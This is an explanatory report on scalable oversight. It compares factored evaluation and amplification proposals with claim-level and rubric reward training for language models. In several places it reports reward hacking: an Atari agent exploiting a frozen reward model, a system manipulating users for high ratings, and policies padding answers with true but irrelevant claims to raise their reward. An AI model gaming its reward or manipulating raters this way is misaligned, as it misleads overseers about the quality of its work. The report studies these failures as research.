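# What claim-level and rubric reward training shows about factored evaluation and amplification

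## Amplification, factored cognition and factored evaluation

Factored evaluation is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to judge directly. The overseer splits the evaluation of an answer into small questions, settles each one separately, and combines the results into an overall verdict. Safety researchers developed the idea in 2018 and 2019, when language models were too weak to carry it out, so human participants had to fill most of the roles.

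Developers now train language models in a way that looks much like factored evaluation. The model being trained, called the policy, writes a whole answer. A second model, the checker, then judges the answer's factual claims one at a time (a claim-level reward) or checks the answer against each item in a list of criteria written for the prompt (a rubric reward). Training pushes the policy towards answers whose parts get good verdicts. How well the results test the older proposal depends on what else it contained, because it involved much more than splitting things up.

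### The supervision problem

A model learns from a training signal, which measures how well it is doing. Theoretical work usually takes this signal for granted, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that in practice it has to come from somewhere. For some tasks, a short program can provide it, for example by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list of numbers is in order. For others, people label examples or judge the model's attempts. But no single person can perform or judge a task such as designing a transit system well. One could build the system and see how well it works, but Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, note that each data point would arrive with a ten-year delay.

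In practice developers fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the real goal. When a policy trains hard on the proxy, its score can rise without the improvement that the score should measure, which is called reward hacking. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a system that maximises user-reported satisfaction and may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear case from Atari games, in which researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its score in the actual game collapsed. The judge that gives the reward therefore has to stay good while the policy is, in effect, searching for its mistakes.

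### Amplification and distillation

Christiano and colleagues proposed to remedy this by strengthening the judge with help from the system being trained. To answer a question Q, a human expert H thinks of a subquestion that would help, gets an agent X's answer to it, and repeats this several times before giving a final answer A. The combination of H and several copies of X is the amplified overseer, written Amplify(X). Amplification means making an overseer more capable by letting it delegate subquestions to copies of itself or to assistants.

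In the second step, called distillation, X trains on the resulting pairs of Q and A so that it learns to give in a single pass the answers that H needed several helpers to reach. Distillation can also mean training a model to produce what the amplified overseer approves of. The improved X then becomes the helper in the next round.

The paper's own illustration is a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. A small part of the question tree, slightly reworded, looks like this:

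- Which design is better?
  - Which would be more useful?
  - Which would cost less?
    - What would construction cost?
      - What did comparable projects cost?
      - How does this project differ from them?
    - What would maintenance cost over time?
  - What could go wrong with each?

At the start, X answers at random, so H can only answer questions that need no help, such as what a comparable project cost. X learns to copy those answers. H can then combine them into an estimate of construction costs, which X learns to give directly. In a later round, H can use that estimate to compare total costs.

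H splits a question only once per round. Repeating the rounds gives the tree its depth, which is the number of levels of splitting between the top question and the smallest ones. A full tree with three subquestions per question and five levels of splitting would end in 243 small questions, but nobody has to work through it. H asks X three questions, and X answers them from its earlier training instead of splitting them further.

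H also has to combine the subanswers into an overall answer. According to Christiano and colleagues, the goal enters the process at this step, because there is no external measure of a good transit system. H's judgments about how much risk is acceptable, or how to weigh cost against convenience, appear only in how H combines the subanswers.

They tested the loop on five toy problems, with a hand-coded program in the place of the human. In one, the agent sees a rule σ for shuffling up to 64 items and has to say where item x ends up after many shuffles. The program splits the question by halving it:

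σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

The answers to two questions about k shuffles thus give the answer to one about 2k shuffles. On all five problems, the agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of examples. Accuracy dropped slightly with each level of depth, because each question depends on several correct answers from the level below. The result supports the loop, but the paper notes that the experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks, which is the loop's main assumption.

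X learned by imitation in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead derive a reward from the amplified overseer and train X to maximise it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls this approval-based amplification and treats it as a separate proposal with its own risks. In the limit, perfect imitation would produce something like an enormous tree of humans consulting humans. A policy trained for approval may come up with ideas no human would have had, but it also has an incentive to win approval with "convincing-sounding but ultimately bad ideas". By this division, claim-level and rubric rewards count as training for approval, though this is an inference and not Hubinger's own classification.

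### Factored cognition

All of this assumes that people can do a large thinking task as many small ones. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, studied that assumption under the name factored cognition, in which each small task comes with little context. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the small tasks as "mostly independent".

Ought presented the project in talks in the spring of 2018. Each question opens a workspace for one person, who can reply, write notes on a scratchpad or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens another workspace with a different person. Each person works only briefly (fifteen minutes, say) and sees only their question and the answers to their subquestions. These limits are meant to prevent anyone from building up an unspoken understanding over hours of reading, so that all the reasoning is in writing and a model could in principle learn from it. To handle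 questions about a whole book, people can pass each other pointers, which are references to a large object that the recipient opens piece by piece.

A system of this kind can run any algorithm, so if it fails on a problem, it must be because people working in short stints could not come up with the right procedure. Ought chose its challenge problems with this in mind. One was an exercise from halfway through a maths textbook, which an ordinary reader solves with concepts from all the earlier chapters. Another was checking a politician's statement, where people seem to weigh evidence against an internal picture they find hard to put into words. Ought set out to learn whether explicit small steps could match that kind of judgement and, given enough of them, exceed it.

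It is not yet settled whether decomposition helps people oversee AI. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had a model split oversight tasks into subtasks, complete the ones it was confident about and leave the rest to human raters. Over 3,957 items, the accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% without this help to 64.5% with it. But on the questions that the comparison model got wrong by itself, where a human check is worth having, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. This is weak evidence against decomposition itself, because on one of the datasets the model had already completed 96% of the subtasks, so the raters were mostly reviewing its answers and did few of the subtasks themselves.

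### From splitting the task to splitting the evaluation

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers by decomposition to having them evaluate finished answers by decomposition. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives a deliberately trivial example. Instead of listing the nouns in a sentence, a participant decides whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question of what the nouns are.

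Ought turned to factored evaluation partly for practical reasons: tasks of any interesting complexity had needed extremely large trees of work, and checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. Two other reasons bear directly on machine learning. First, if experts or models trained end to end can already produce good answers, it makes sense to use them as they are rather than rebuild their abilities out of small steps. Second, a demonstration is an incomplete guide for a learner that cannot copy it exactly, because it does not rank the learner's imperfect attempts. An evaluation does rank them, so it can serve as a reward.

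Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder and president, presented this scheme as "factored evaluation" in a 2019 talk. He asked his audience to imagine experts who care only about the score they get, and someone who knows far less than they do and wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery. The problem is how that person can reward the experts so that they answer as helpfully as a friend would.

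His demonstration used Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. A judge who has not read the article on it must choose between two plausible answers, that the plan had fundamental flaws or that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge asks for the best argument on one side and hears that a television programme built a boat from the material. The judge then asks how strong that argument is, and someone replies that a certain claim refutes it. The judge must now find out whether the claim is true and whether, if true, it would refute the argument.

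Checking whether the claim is true means comparing quotations from the article, one of which reports that the programme's makers doubted the method would work at full scale. This is a leaf check, a verdict on one of the smallest parts of the answer. Quotations can't settle the separate question of whether a true claim refutes an argument. Judgements of this second kind recur at every level of the tree. The one at the top, the root judgement, is about whether the parts, taken as true, make the whole answer good.

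In Ought's experiments, the judge could read at most 650 characters of a music review and had to say what the reviewer thought of the album. Two experts, one honest and one trying to trick the judge, had read the whole review, and neither could misquote it. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each went to a fresh judge who faced the same choice between an honest and a dishonest answer.

Ought reported that it had not yet shown the method to work reliably. Evaluation trees also grew large: one took 22 participants and 195 assignments over more than two months without producing a top-level answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies for asking questions would emerge from play, but they did not. In one strategy, called Claim Validation, participants split each expert's answer into distinct claims and demanded evidence for every one, which closely resembles a claim-level reward. Ought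 thought this strategy promising but, like the others, insufficient by itself. A further experiment on trees of claims in 2020 had mixed results.

### Recursive reward modelling and the cost of splitting

Leike and colleagues described a similar arrangement in terms of reinforcement learning. In recursive reward modelling, the user first trains an agent on a task that people can judge unaided. That agent then helps the user evaluate the next agent, which can therefore take on a harder task, and the process repeats. Their example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user too long, so a helper summarises the plot, checks the grammar, follows the development of the characters and assesses the flow of the prose. The user bases the reward on these reports. The scheme divides only the evaluation into parts, while a single agent writes the whole novel. Leike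 and colleagues regard the scheme as an instance of iterated amplification, with a learned reward in place of imitation.

It requires the helper's task to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. Evaluating must also be easier than producing. They think this holds for many tasks, but not, for instance, for a bare yes-or-no question, unless the user also wants an explanation. The split of the evaluation must be exhaustive, because if nobody assesses some aspect, the new agent may push it in an arbitrary direction. They proposed having one agent suggest the split and another look for omissions. They left open whether a helper's mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

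Splitting only the evaluation is attractive largely because it is more efficient. Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to perform as well as others and cost no more, so that developers would have no incentive to build unaligned ones. Hubinger separates this into two questions: whether a leading team could train a system this way without losing its lead, and whether the finished system is good enough for what people want from it. A system that had to reason through a tree of fifteen-minute tasks for every question would do badly on the second. Christiano and colleagues observed that dividing a problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole, so their method uses the tree only during training.

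Factored evaluation goes further, because the policy never has to decompose anything. The policy can be the best end-to-end model available, and only the overseer has to work through a tree of subquestions, and only during training. That may still be a lot of work, judging by Ought's unfinished trees. Factored cognition was also meant to produce a written record of how a system arrived at its answer. A policy trained end to end leaves no such record to supervise, so safety depends on the quality of the evaluation.

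### What the theory relies on

Together, these proposals rely on five properties against which one can compare a present-day training run. None of the works sets out a single list of requirements, and they differ in how much they rely on each property.

1. Isolated checks. Whoever settles a small question sees that question and the little material it needs. Ought enforced this most strictly. A checker that reads the entire answer before ruling on one claim may be closer to a holistic judge, a model that grades the whole answer at once.
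2. Recursion. A part that is still too hard to judge splits again, until the leaves are easy. One level is enough only for answers whose parts are easy to begin with.
3. A judged step from parts to whole. Someone has to decide what the verdicts jointly imply and whether the parts cover everything that matters. A fixed formula for adding up verdicts makes that decision in advance, for every answer alike.
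4. Checkers weaker than the system they judge. Ought created this gap artificially, with judges who could not read the text. In amplification the helpers are copies of the current agent, so each one is weaker than the agent that the next round should produce.
5. Repeated rounds. The improved agent goes back into the overseer, which is how the overseer is supposed to keep ahead of the policy. Training once against a fixed checker leaves this out.

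## How a claim-level or rubric reward is computed

Claim-level and rubric rewards both combine many small judgments about a finished answer into a single number. For a claim-level reward, a model splits the answer into claims after the policy has written it, so checking the claims can't reveal what the answer leaves out. A person or a model writes the criteria for a rubric reward before any answer exists, which means that checking them will miss mistakes nobody anticipated.

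### Extracting, searching and judging

The claim-level pipeline began as a way to measure factual accuracy rather than to train for it. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores biographies written by language models. A sentence was often too large a unit to score, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The method therefore breaks a biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and compares each fact with Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. A biography of 110 to 155 words contained 26 to 41 facts on average, and human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which a model reads retrieved passages and decides whether each fact is true or false.

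FActScore gives every fact the same weight. It measures precision (how much of what the answer states is right) but not recall (how much of what it should state is there). Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Human annotators could mark a fact as irrelevant to the prompt, and in the published scores an irrelevant fact counts against a model as much as an unsupported one. The automatic version dropped this safeguard, because its checker could only choose between true and false.

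*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the method to ordinary questions, where answers mix facts with advice, examples and opinions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker. VeriScore has three steps before any scoring.

1. **Extract.** A model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with up to three sentences before and one after for context. It lists the verifiable claims, each describing one event or state in enough detail to look up, and skips everything else.
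2. **Search.** Each claim becomes a Google query, word for word. The pipeline keeps the title, snippet and link of up to ten results.
3. **Judge.** A model reads the claim and its search results and rules it supported or unsupported. Every part of the claim needs support, so "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California" fails if the results confirm the founder but not the year.

A verdict of "unsupported" rarely means that a claim is false. Annotators checked 320 claims against search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Song and colleagues merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one category, so a policy trained on these verdicts can lose points for a true statement that no search snippet confirms.

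The score also depends on how finely the extractor splits an answer into claims. Song and colleagues found that an earlier method, SAFE, split one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, beginning with the claim that it is a place. If the evidence supports all four, the answer gets credit four times for roughly one fact. Other statements lose their meaning when split, such as Song and colleagues' example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

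VeriScore takes the harmonic mean of precision and an estimate of recall, which keeps a very short answer from scoring perfectly. The recall estimate is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of claims in models' answers to that kind of question. It counts supported claims without checking whether they are the facts the question called for.

### From verdicts to an update

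Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned these counts into a training reward at Meta. Their policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and only claims in the answer count. Output in the wrong format scores −1. Otherwise the reward is:

R = F/(T+1) + λ·log(1+F) + μ·b

Here T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number that the checker finds supported. b is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer and 0 if not. λ is the weight on detail, and μ is the weight on overall quality.

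The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when an answer has no claims. This also favours longer answers a little, because one supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while thirty out of thirty score 0.97. The second term rewards detail, with diminishing returns.

The third term is a holistic judgment and doesn't use decomposition. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which training started, writes its own answer to the question and then decides whether that answer or the policy's is better overall. Chen and colleagues added this term because a policy can raise the other two terms with true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

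Group-relative training, or GRPO, has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's score with the group average. *OR Else* (2026) calls the difference the group-relative advantage. Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and answers that score below it less likely, and the larger the difference, the stronger the push.

In Chen and colleagues' version, every word of an answer gets the same advantage. The verdicts on individual claims affect the total reward, but the training signal doesn't show which claim failed. An unsupported claim in a high-scoring answer therefore becomes more likely, along with the rest of it.

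A constructed example shows how the terms trade off. Suppose λ and μ are both 0.1, one of the settings Chen and colleagues tried, and logarithms are natural. Answer A is useful but has two unsupported claims. Answer B is correct and very short. The judge prefers both A and B to the reference answer. Answer C makes thirty claims, all true, but it is off topic and the judge prefers the reference answer.

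| Answer | Supported / total claims | Precision term | Detail term | Quality term | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 / 10 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.05 | −0.03 |
| B | 2 / 2 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.88 | −0.20 |
| C | 30 / 30 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0 | 1.31 | +0.23 |

C gets the highest reward by a wide margin. Compared with A, it gains 0.24 on precision and 0.12 on detail, and loses only 0.10 for being off topic. If these three answers formed a group, training would make C more likely and A, the most useful of them, slightly less likely. A would score higher than C only if μ were above about 0.36.

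If we remove the detail term, as Chen and colleagues did for their main model, C still wins, with 0.97 to A's 0.83. But an on-topic answer with ten supported claims out of ten would then score 1.01 and beat C, whereas with the detail term it would lose by 1.25 to 1.31. VeriScore's own formula also ranks C first, giving A 0.80, B 0.33 and C a perfect 1 when K is set to 10.

This arithmetic shows which answers the formula favours, but not what a policy will learn. GRPO can only strengthen answers that the policy writes, so the policy must first write something like C. The Leon Wildes answer suggests that this happens.

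### Scoring against a rubric

For rubric rewards, most of the work comes before training. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, with access to a reference answer that stood in for expert guidance. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gave it a weight. Each criterion had to make sense by itself, so that a checker could apply it without outside knowledge.

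During training, a checker decides whether the answer meets each criterion. In one variant, Gunjal and colleagues had it judge each criterion independently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) put all the criteria for a prompt into a single request. Either way, the checker reads the whole answer, so its verdicts are less isolated than VeriScore's, where the judge sees only a claim and some search results. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the checker the full rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10, which is close to using a holistic judge with a checklist.

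Mahmoud and colleagues combine the verdicts with a formula that allows negative weights:

R = [ Σ w·g (over criteria with w > 0) + Σ |w|·(1 − g) (over criteria with w < 0) ] / Σ |w|

For each criterion, w is its weight, and g is 1 if the checker finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 if not. An answer earns points for doing what the positively weighted criteria describe and for avoiding the faults described by the negatively weighted ones. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is.

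One of Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubrics is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The usual calculation gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is risky. Suppose answer D does the calculation and recommends the full 780 without a warning. Answer E recommends 150 and explains why, but shows no working. With the sample rubric's weights, Mahmoud and colleagues' formula gives the following scores.

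| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Points for D | Points for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why only part of the dose comes first | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps, then adjusts for safety | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the blood values as a reason for caution | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
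| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total out of 23 | | 8 (0.35) | 10 (0.43) |

D recommends five times the reference dose but trails by only 0.09. The verdicts in the table are all correct, so the small gap comes from the weights, which the rubric's author set without anticipating an answer like D. A single lenient verdict would also reverse the order, because D would score 0.48 if the checker credited D's steps without the safety adjustment.

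The sign of a weight also has to match the wording of its criterion. In the medical rubric, the pitfall with weight −1 describes a mistake. In Gunjal and colleagues' sample rubric for a chemistry question, the pitfall with weight −1 requires the answer to avoid a mistake. Read literally, the formula would take a point from answers that avoid it. Gunjal and colleagues state that for their own training runs they worded pitfalls positively and gave them a positive weight.

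Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) combine the two approaches in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*. Before training, they have the starting model answer each question eight times, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the important supported ones as a checklist. During training, a checker marks each item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. An off-topic answer like C would miss nearly every item. However, the checklist can only contain facts the starting model already produced, and the final reward is another fixed weighted sum.

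### The pipeline as a tree

Ought (2020) tested factored evaluation on claims about film reviews, and its trees provide a close comparison. An expert who had read the review made a claim about it, the root claim, and backed it with subclaims and quotations. Other participants, who had not read the review, each judged a single step. Side by side, the two structures look like this:

```
CLAIM-LEVEL REWARD              FACTORED EVALUATION (Ought)

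How good is the answer?         Is the root claim true?
= a fixed formula               = a person judges, assuming
|                               |  the subclaims are true
|                               |
+-- Is claim 1 supported?       +-- Is subclaim 1 true?
|     search results            |     quotations, rebuttals
|                               |
+-- Is claim 2 supported?       +-- Is subclaim 2 true?
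|     search results            |     quotations, rebuttals
|                               |
+-- Is claim 3 supported?       +-- Is subclaim 3 true?
      search results                  quotations, rebuttals
```

Chen and colleagues present their reward as a way to reduce false statements. They don't describe it as a form of factored evaluation, so the comparison is an inference.

The leaf checks in the two trees are closely alike, because in both the judge sees one claim and a little evidence, and nothing else from the answer or the argument. But Ought had a second expert pick quotations that might undermine each step, while in VeriScore nobody argues against a claim.

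The two trees differ at the root. Ought asked some participants how likely the root claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. A claim-level reward replaces that judgement with a formula written before training, so nobody has the job of looking for a gap between the subclaims and the root claim. People given that job can still miss a gap. One of Ought's root claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were about the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. They looked convincing together, and the participants missed that the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history.

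Ought also used a fixed rule to combine its verdicts, failing the whole tree if any step looked weak. But those steps included the judgement about the root claim. An all-or-nothing reward that failed an answer for any false claim would use the same rule without that judgement.

The quality term in Chen and colleagues' reward is a verdict on the whole answer, but it is not a root judgement either, because it is not based on the tree's lower levels. The judge compares two complete answers without seeing which claims the checker supported, and the formula adds this verdict to the other terms.

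The depth of the left-hand tree depends on what counts as a level. Ought counted quotations, so in its numbering a root claim with subclaims and quotations has depth 2, and an answer with claims and search results would too. One could also count the sentences that VeriScore's extractor works through, or the parts of a claim that each need support. From here on, this report counts a level only where something is split into parts that get their own verdicts, and evidence does not count. By this count, claim-level and rubric rewards have depth 1 and a holistic judge has depth 0. Ought's largest trees in this experiment also have depth 1, one less than in its own numbering, and differ from a claim-level reward mainly in that someone judged the top step.

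### Making the checks fast enough for training

The checking has to happen during training, because each GRPO update uses the scores of answers the policy has just generated. The original VeriScore took about 2 minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues trained on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so scoring the answers one at a time would have taken roughly 22 days. Earlier researchers had avoided the problem by scoring answers in advance and training on fixed pairs of better and worse ones.

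Chen and colleagues cut scoring time to under 5 seconds per answer, mostly by sending all of an answer's sentences to the extractor together, running the searches in parallel, and then sending all the claims to the judge as a batch. At that speed, scoring every answer one at a time would take about 22 hours. Extraction and judging ran on eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which occupied 32 GPUs. The rest of the training run used 40, so checking used nearly half of the GPUs.

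The claims can be checked in parallel because no claim's verdict depends on another's. In a deeper tree, checks on the same level could still run in parallel, but a judgement that depends on results from the level below would have to wait for them.

Others have saved time by giving up part of the structure. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to extract and judge all the claims in an answer together, using evidence from Google Search. The model still outputs separate verdicts, but it reads everything at once, so the checks are no longer isolated. Li and colleagues do all their searching before training starts. During training, a small model trained on the earlier verdicts scores each claim in the answer without seeing any evidence.

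## The case that these rewards confirm factored evaluation

If factored evaluation works, an overseer that splits its judgement into small checks can improve a policy that answers in one go. Ought's experiments did not test this, because people judged the answers and no model was trained on their verdicts. Developers have since trained policies on verdicts from small checks, and the policies have mostly improved. The developers were not trying to test an oversight proposal, so the link to factored evaluation remains an inference.

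### More true claims and fewer false ones

The clearest case is the VeriScore reward of Chen and colleagues. Their policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered from memory, while the Llama-3.3-70B checkers could search the web. Before any reinforcement learning, the model wrote ten answers to each of about 3,000 prompts and trained on the most precise ones, mainly to learn to reason first and answer second. Chen and colleagues then continued in two ways. Offline, they trained on fixed pairs of more and less precise answers. Online, they used GRPO with a reward made of precision and the holistic comparison, without the detail term. These are the averages over six benchmarks:

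| Model | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| After training on its own best answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| Then offline training | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| Then online training instead | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

Online training raised precision on every benchmark, by 19 to 33 points. Supported claims increased while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, so the policy did not become more precise by saying less. The trained policy was also more precise than DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0 with about as many supported claims.

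Detail improved less evenly. The number of supported claims hardly changed on two benchmarks but more than doubled on Factory-Hard, a set of prompts that even leading models handle badly. On that set, the judge preferred the starting model's answers slightly more often than the trained policy's, so some of the added claims may be padding.

Chen and colleagues scored the final answers with different models from those used for the reward. VeriScore's original extractor and verifier checked the claims, and GPT-4o replaced the 8B judge for the win rate. This suggests that the policy had not merely learned the quirks of one checker. But the evaluation used the same method as the reward, and no person checked the results.

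A later audit, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), gives this case a little support. Two people labeled 300 claims from the study's own models by hand. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A rise in supported claims is therefore probably real, even if the precision figures are too low.

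### What the leaf checks could not do

Chen and colleagues also trained policies with different parts of the reward switched on. The numbers in brackets are the weights on detail and on the holistic comparison.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (0.01, 0) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
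| Precision and holistic comparison (0, 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (0.01, 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (0.1, 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone, a pure claim-level reward, raised precision by 24.7 points, slightly more than the main model gained. The leaf checks therefore account for the factual improvement. But GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers more often than not. When Chen and colleagues added the detail term, supported claims went up again and precision rose to the highest in the table, but the win rate fell to 36.9%, the lowest, because the answers had filled up with general statements that were true but irrelevant.

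The holistic comparison fixed this but lowered precision by 1.6 points. It also explains much of the difference in win rate between online and offline training. Chen and colleagues had picked the offline pairs for precision, so it is fairer to compare offline training, which had a win rate of 37.8%, with online training on precision alone, which had 43.5%. The other 10.9 points of the gap came with the holistic term.

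A defender of factored evaluation can argue that the failure supports the theory, which requires a root judgement as well as leaf checks. Here nobody assessed relevance, and the answers drifted off topic, much as Leike and colleagues had warned.

The repair is weaker evidence for factored evaluation because it relied on an 8B model comparing two whole answers, which is the undivided judgement that factored evaluation is meant to replace. The comparison worked because a small model can tell whether an answer to a question about Leon Wildes is about him. If the answer were a design for a transit system, nobody could make this comparison reliably.

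### Reruns of the same reward

The effect depends heavily on the policy. In *Only Say What You Know*, training on a VeriScore reward raised Llama-3.1-8B from 61.5 to 68.0 on VeriScore's combined measure and Qwen3-14B from 67.5 to 69.2. Two smaller Qwen3 models fell by less than a point.

Amatya and colleagues saw almost no improvement from training with Chen and colleagues' reward. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8 to 36.9, and the number of supported claims fell. They ran a tenth of the published training and updated only a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and they accept that their result doesn't test the method at its full training budget. They also found true but irrelevant claims in 36% of the policy's biographies. The figure was between 36% and 46% for every long-answer method they tested, so this reward probably didn't teach the policy to include such claims,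 but it doesn't discourage them either.

### Replacing the holistic judge with a rubric

A rubric can partly replace the holistic judge that Chen and colleagues used. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote a list of required and optional points for each question and compared several rewards on two small models. One model was an 8B Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. Their grounding score gives an answer 1 if every factual sentence has support and 0 otherwise.

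Rewarding grounding alone raised the Llama model's average grounding score from 0.206 to 0.512, but its coverage of the listed points fell from 0.364 to 0.163 as it learned to say less. When grounding and the rubric were weighted equally, without a holistic judge, the model scored 0.499 on grounding and 0.457 on coverage. It kept nearly all of the grounding gain and covered more than it had before training. The same reward also improved both scores on Qwen3-4B, though only by a few hundredths.

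The lists did not capture everything. After this training, both models got worse on creative-writing prompts, which were not part of the comparison's factual benchmarks. Adding a small holistic term raised both above their starting level.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026) applies a similar combination to a medical model with 235 billion parameters. One checker judges each rubric item separately. A second searches medical sources for each factual claim until it has enough evidence, then marks the claim supported, refuted or uncertain. A plain penalty for false claims would encourage the policy to pad its answers with trivial truths or shorten them. The developers therefore merge repeated claims and apply the full penalty only to answers that already do very well on the rubric.

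The developers compared the finished model with a version trained without the factual reward. With the reward, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%, while the score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, fell from 66.2 to 65.1. This is good evidence that claim checks still help a much larger policy, although they measured the result with a more careful version of the same checking pipeline.

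### Deep-research agents

Deep-research agents search many sources and write a long report with citations, so they come closer to the work that factored evaluation was meant for. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen3-8B to search and write reports by imitating GPT-5. After this training, the model averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards raised the average to 65.6, about level with OpenAI's deep-research system at 64.9.

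The gain from training depends heavily on the rubric's criteria. In a shorter experiment, training with a single general rubric barely changed the average score (54.7 before, 54.8 after). Rubrics that a model wrote for each question from memory raised it to 55.6, and rubrics it wrote after a web search raised it to 56.7. In the full method, a model keeps adding criteria during training. It compares several of the policy's latest reports, notes what the good ones found, and writes negative criteria against tricks such as copying sources word for word. Without these additions, the average was up to 2 points lower.

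All four benchmarks are scored with rubrics, as the policy's answers were in training. But its average on questions with short, known answers also rose, from 58.0 to 61.3, though the reinforcement learning used only long-form prompts. This suggests that the policy learned more than how to satisfy rubrics. However, this experiment is a less clean test of overseer-only decomposition than Chen and colleagues' because the agent breaks its own work into several searches before it writes.

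### Checklists against reward models

The usual alternative to these rewards is a reward model, which learns from people's preferences between answers and gives each whole answer a single score. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) compared the two on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each of 130,000 instructions, a 72B model used answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail, then turned the list into weighted yes-or-no questions.

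The same 72B model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on each question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. When a short program could answer a question, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they averaged in its result too. The policy learned offline from pairs of answers that differed clearly on at least one question. All five benchmarks measure how well a model follows instructions, the last two on everyday requests.

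| Training signal | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| 72B judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| 72B judge with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

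Only the checklist improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The paper's title overstates the results in its table, since Skywork won on both everyday benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval. Checklists did best on instructions with many explicit requirements, the kind of task that a list of separate checks fits most closely.

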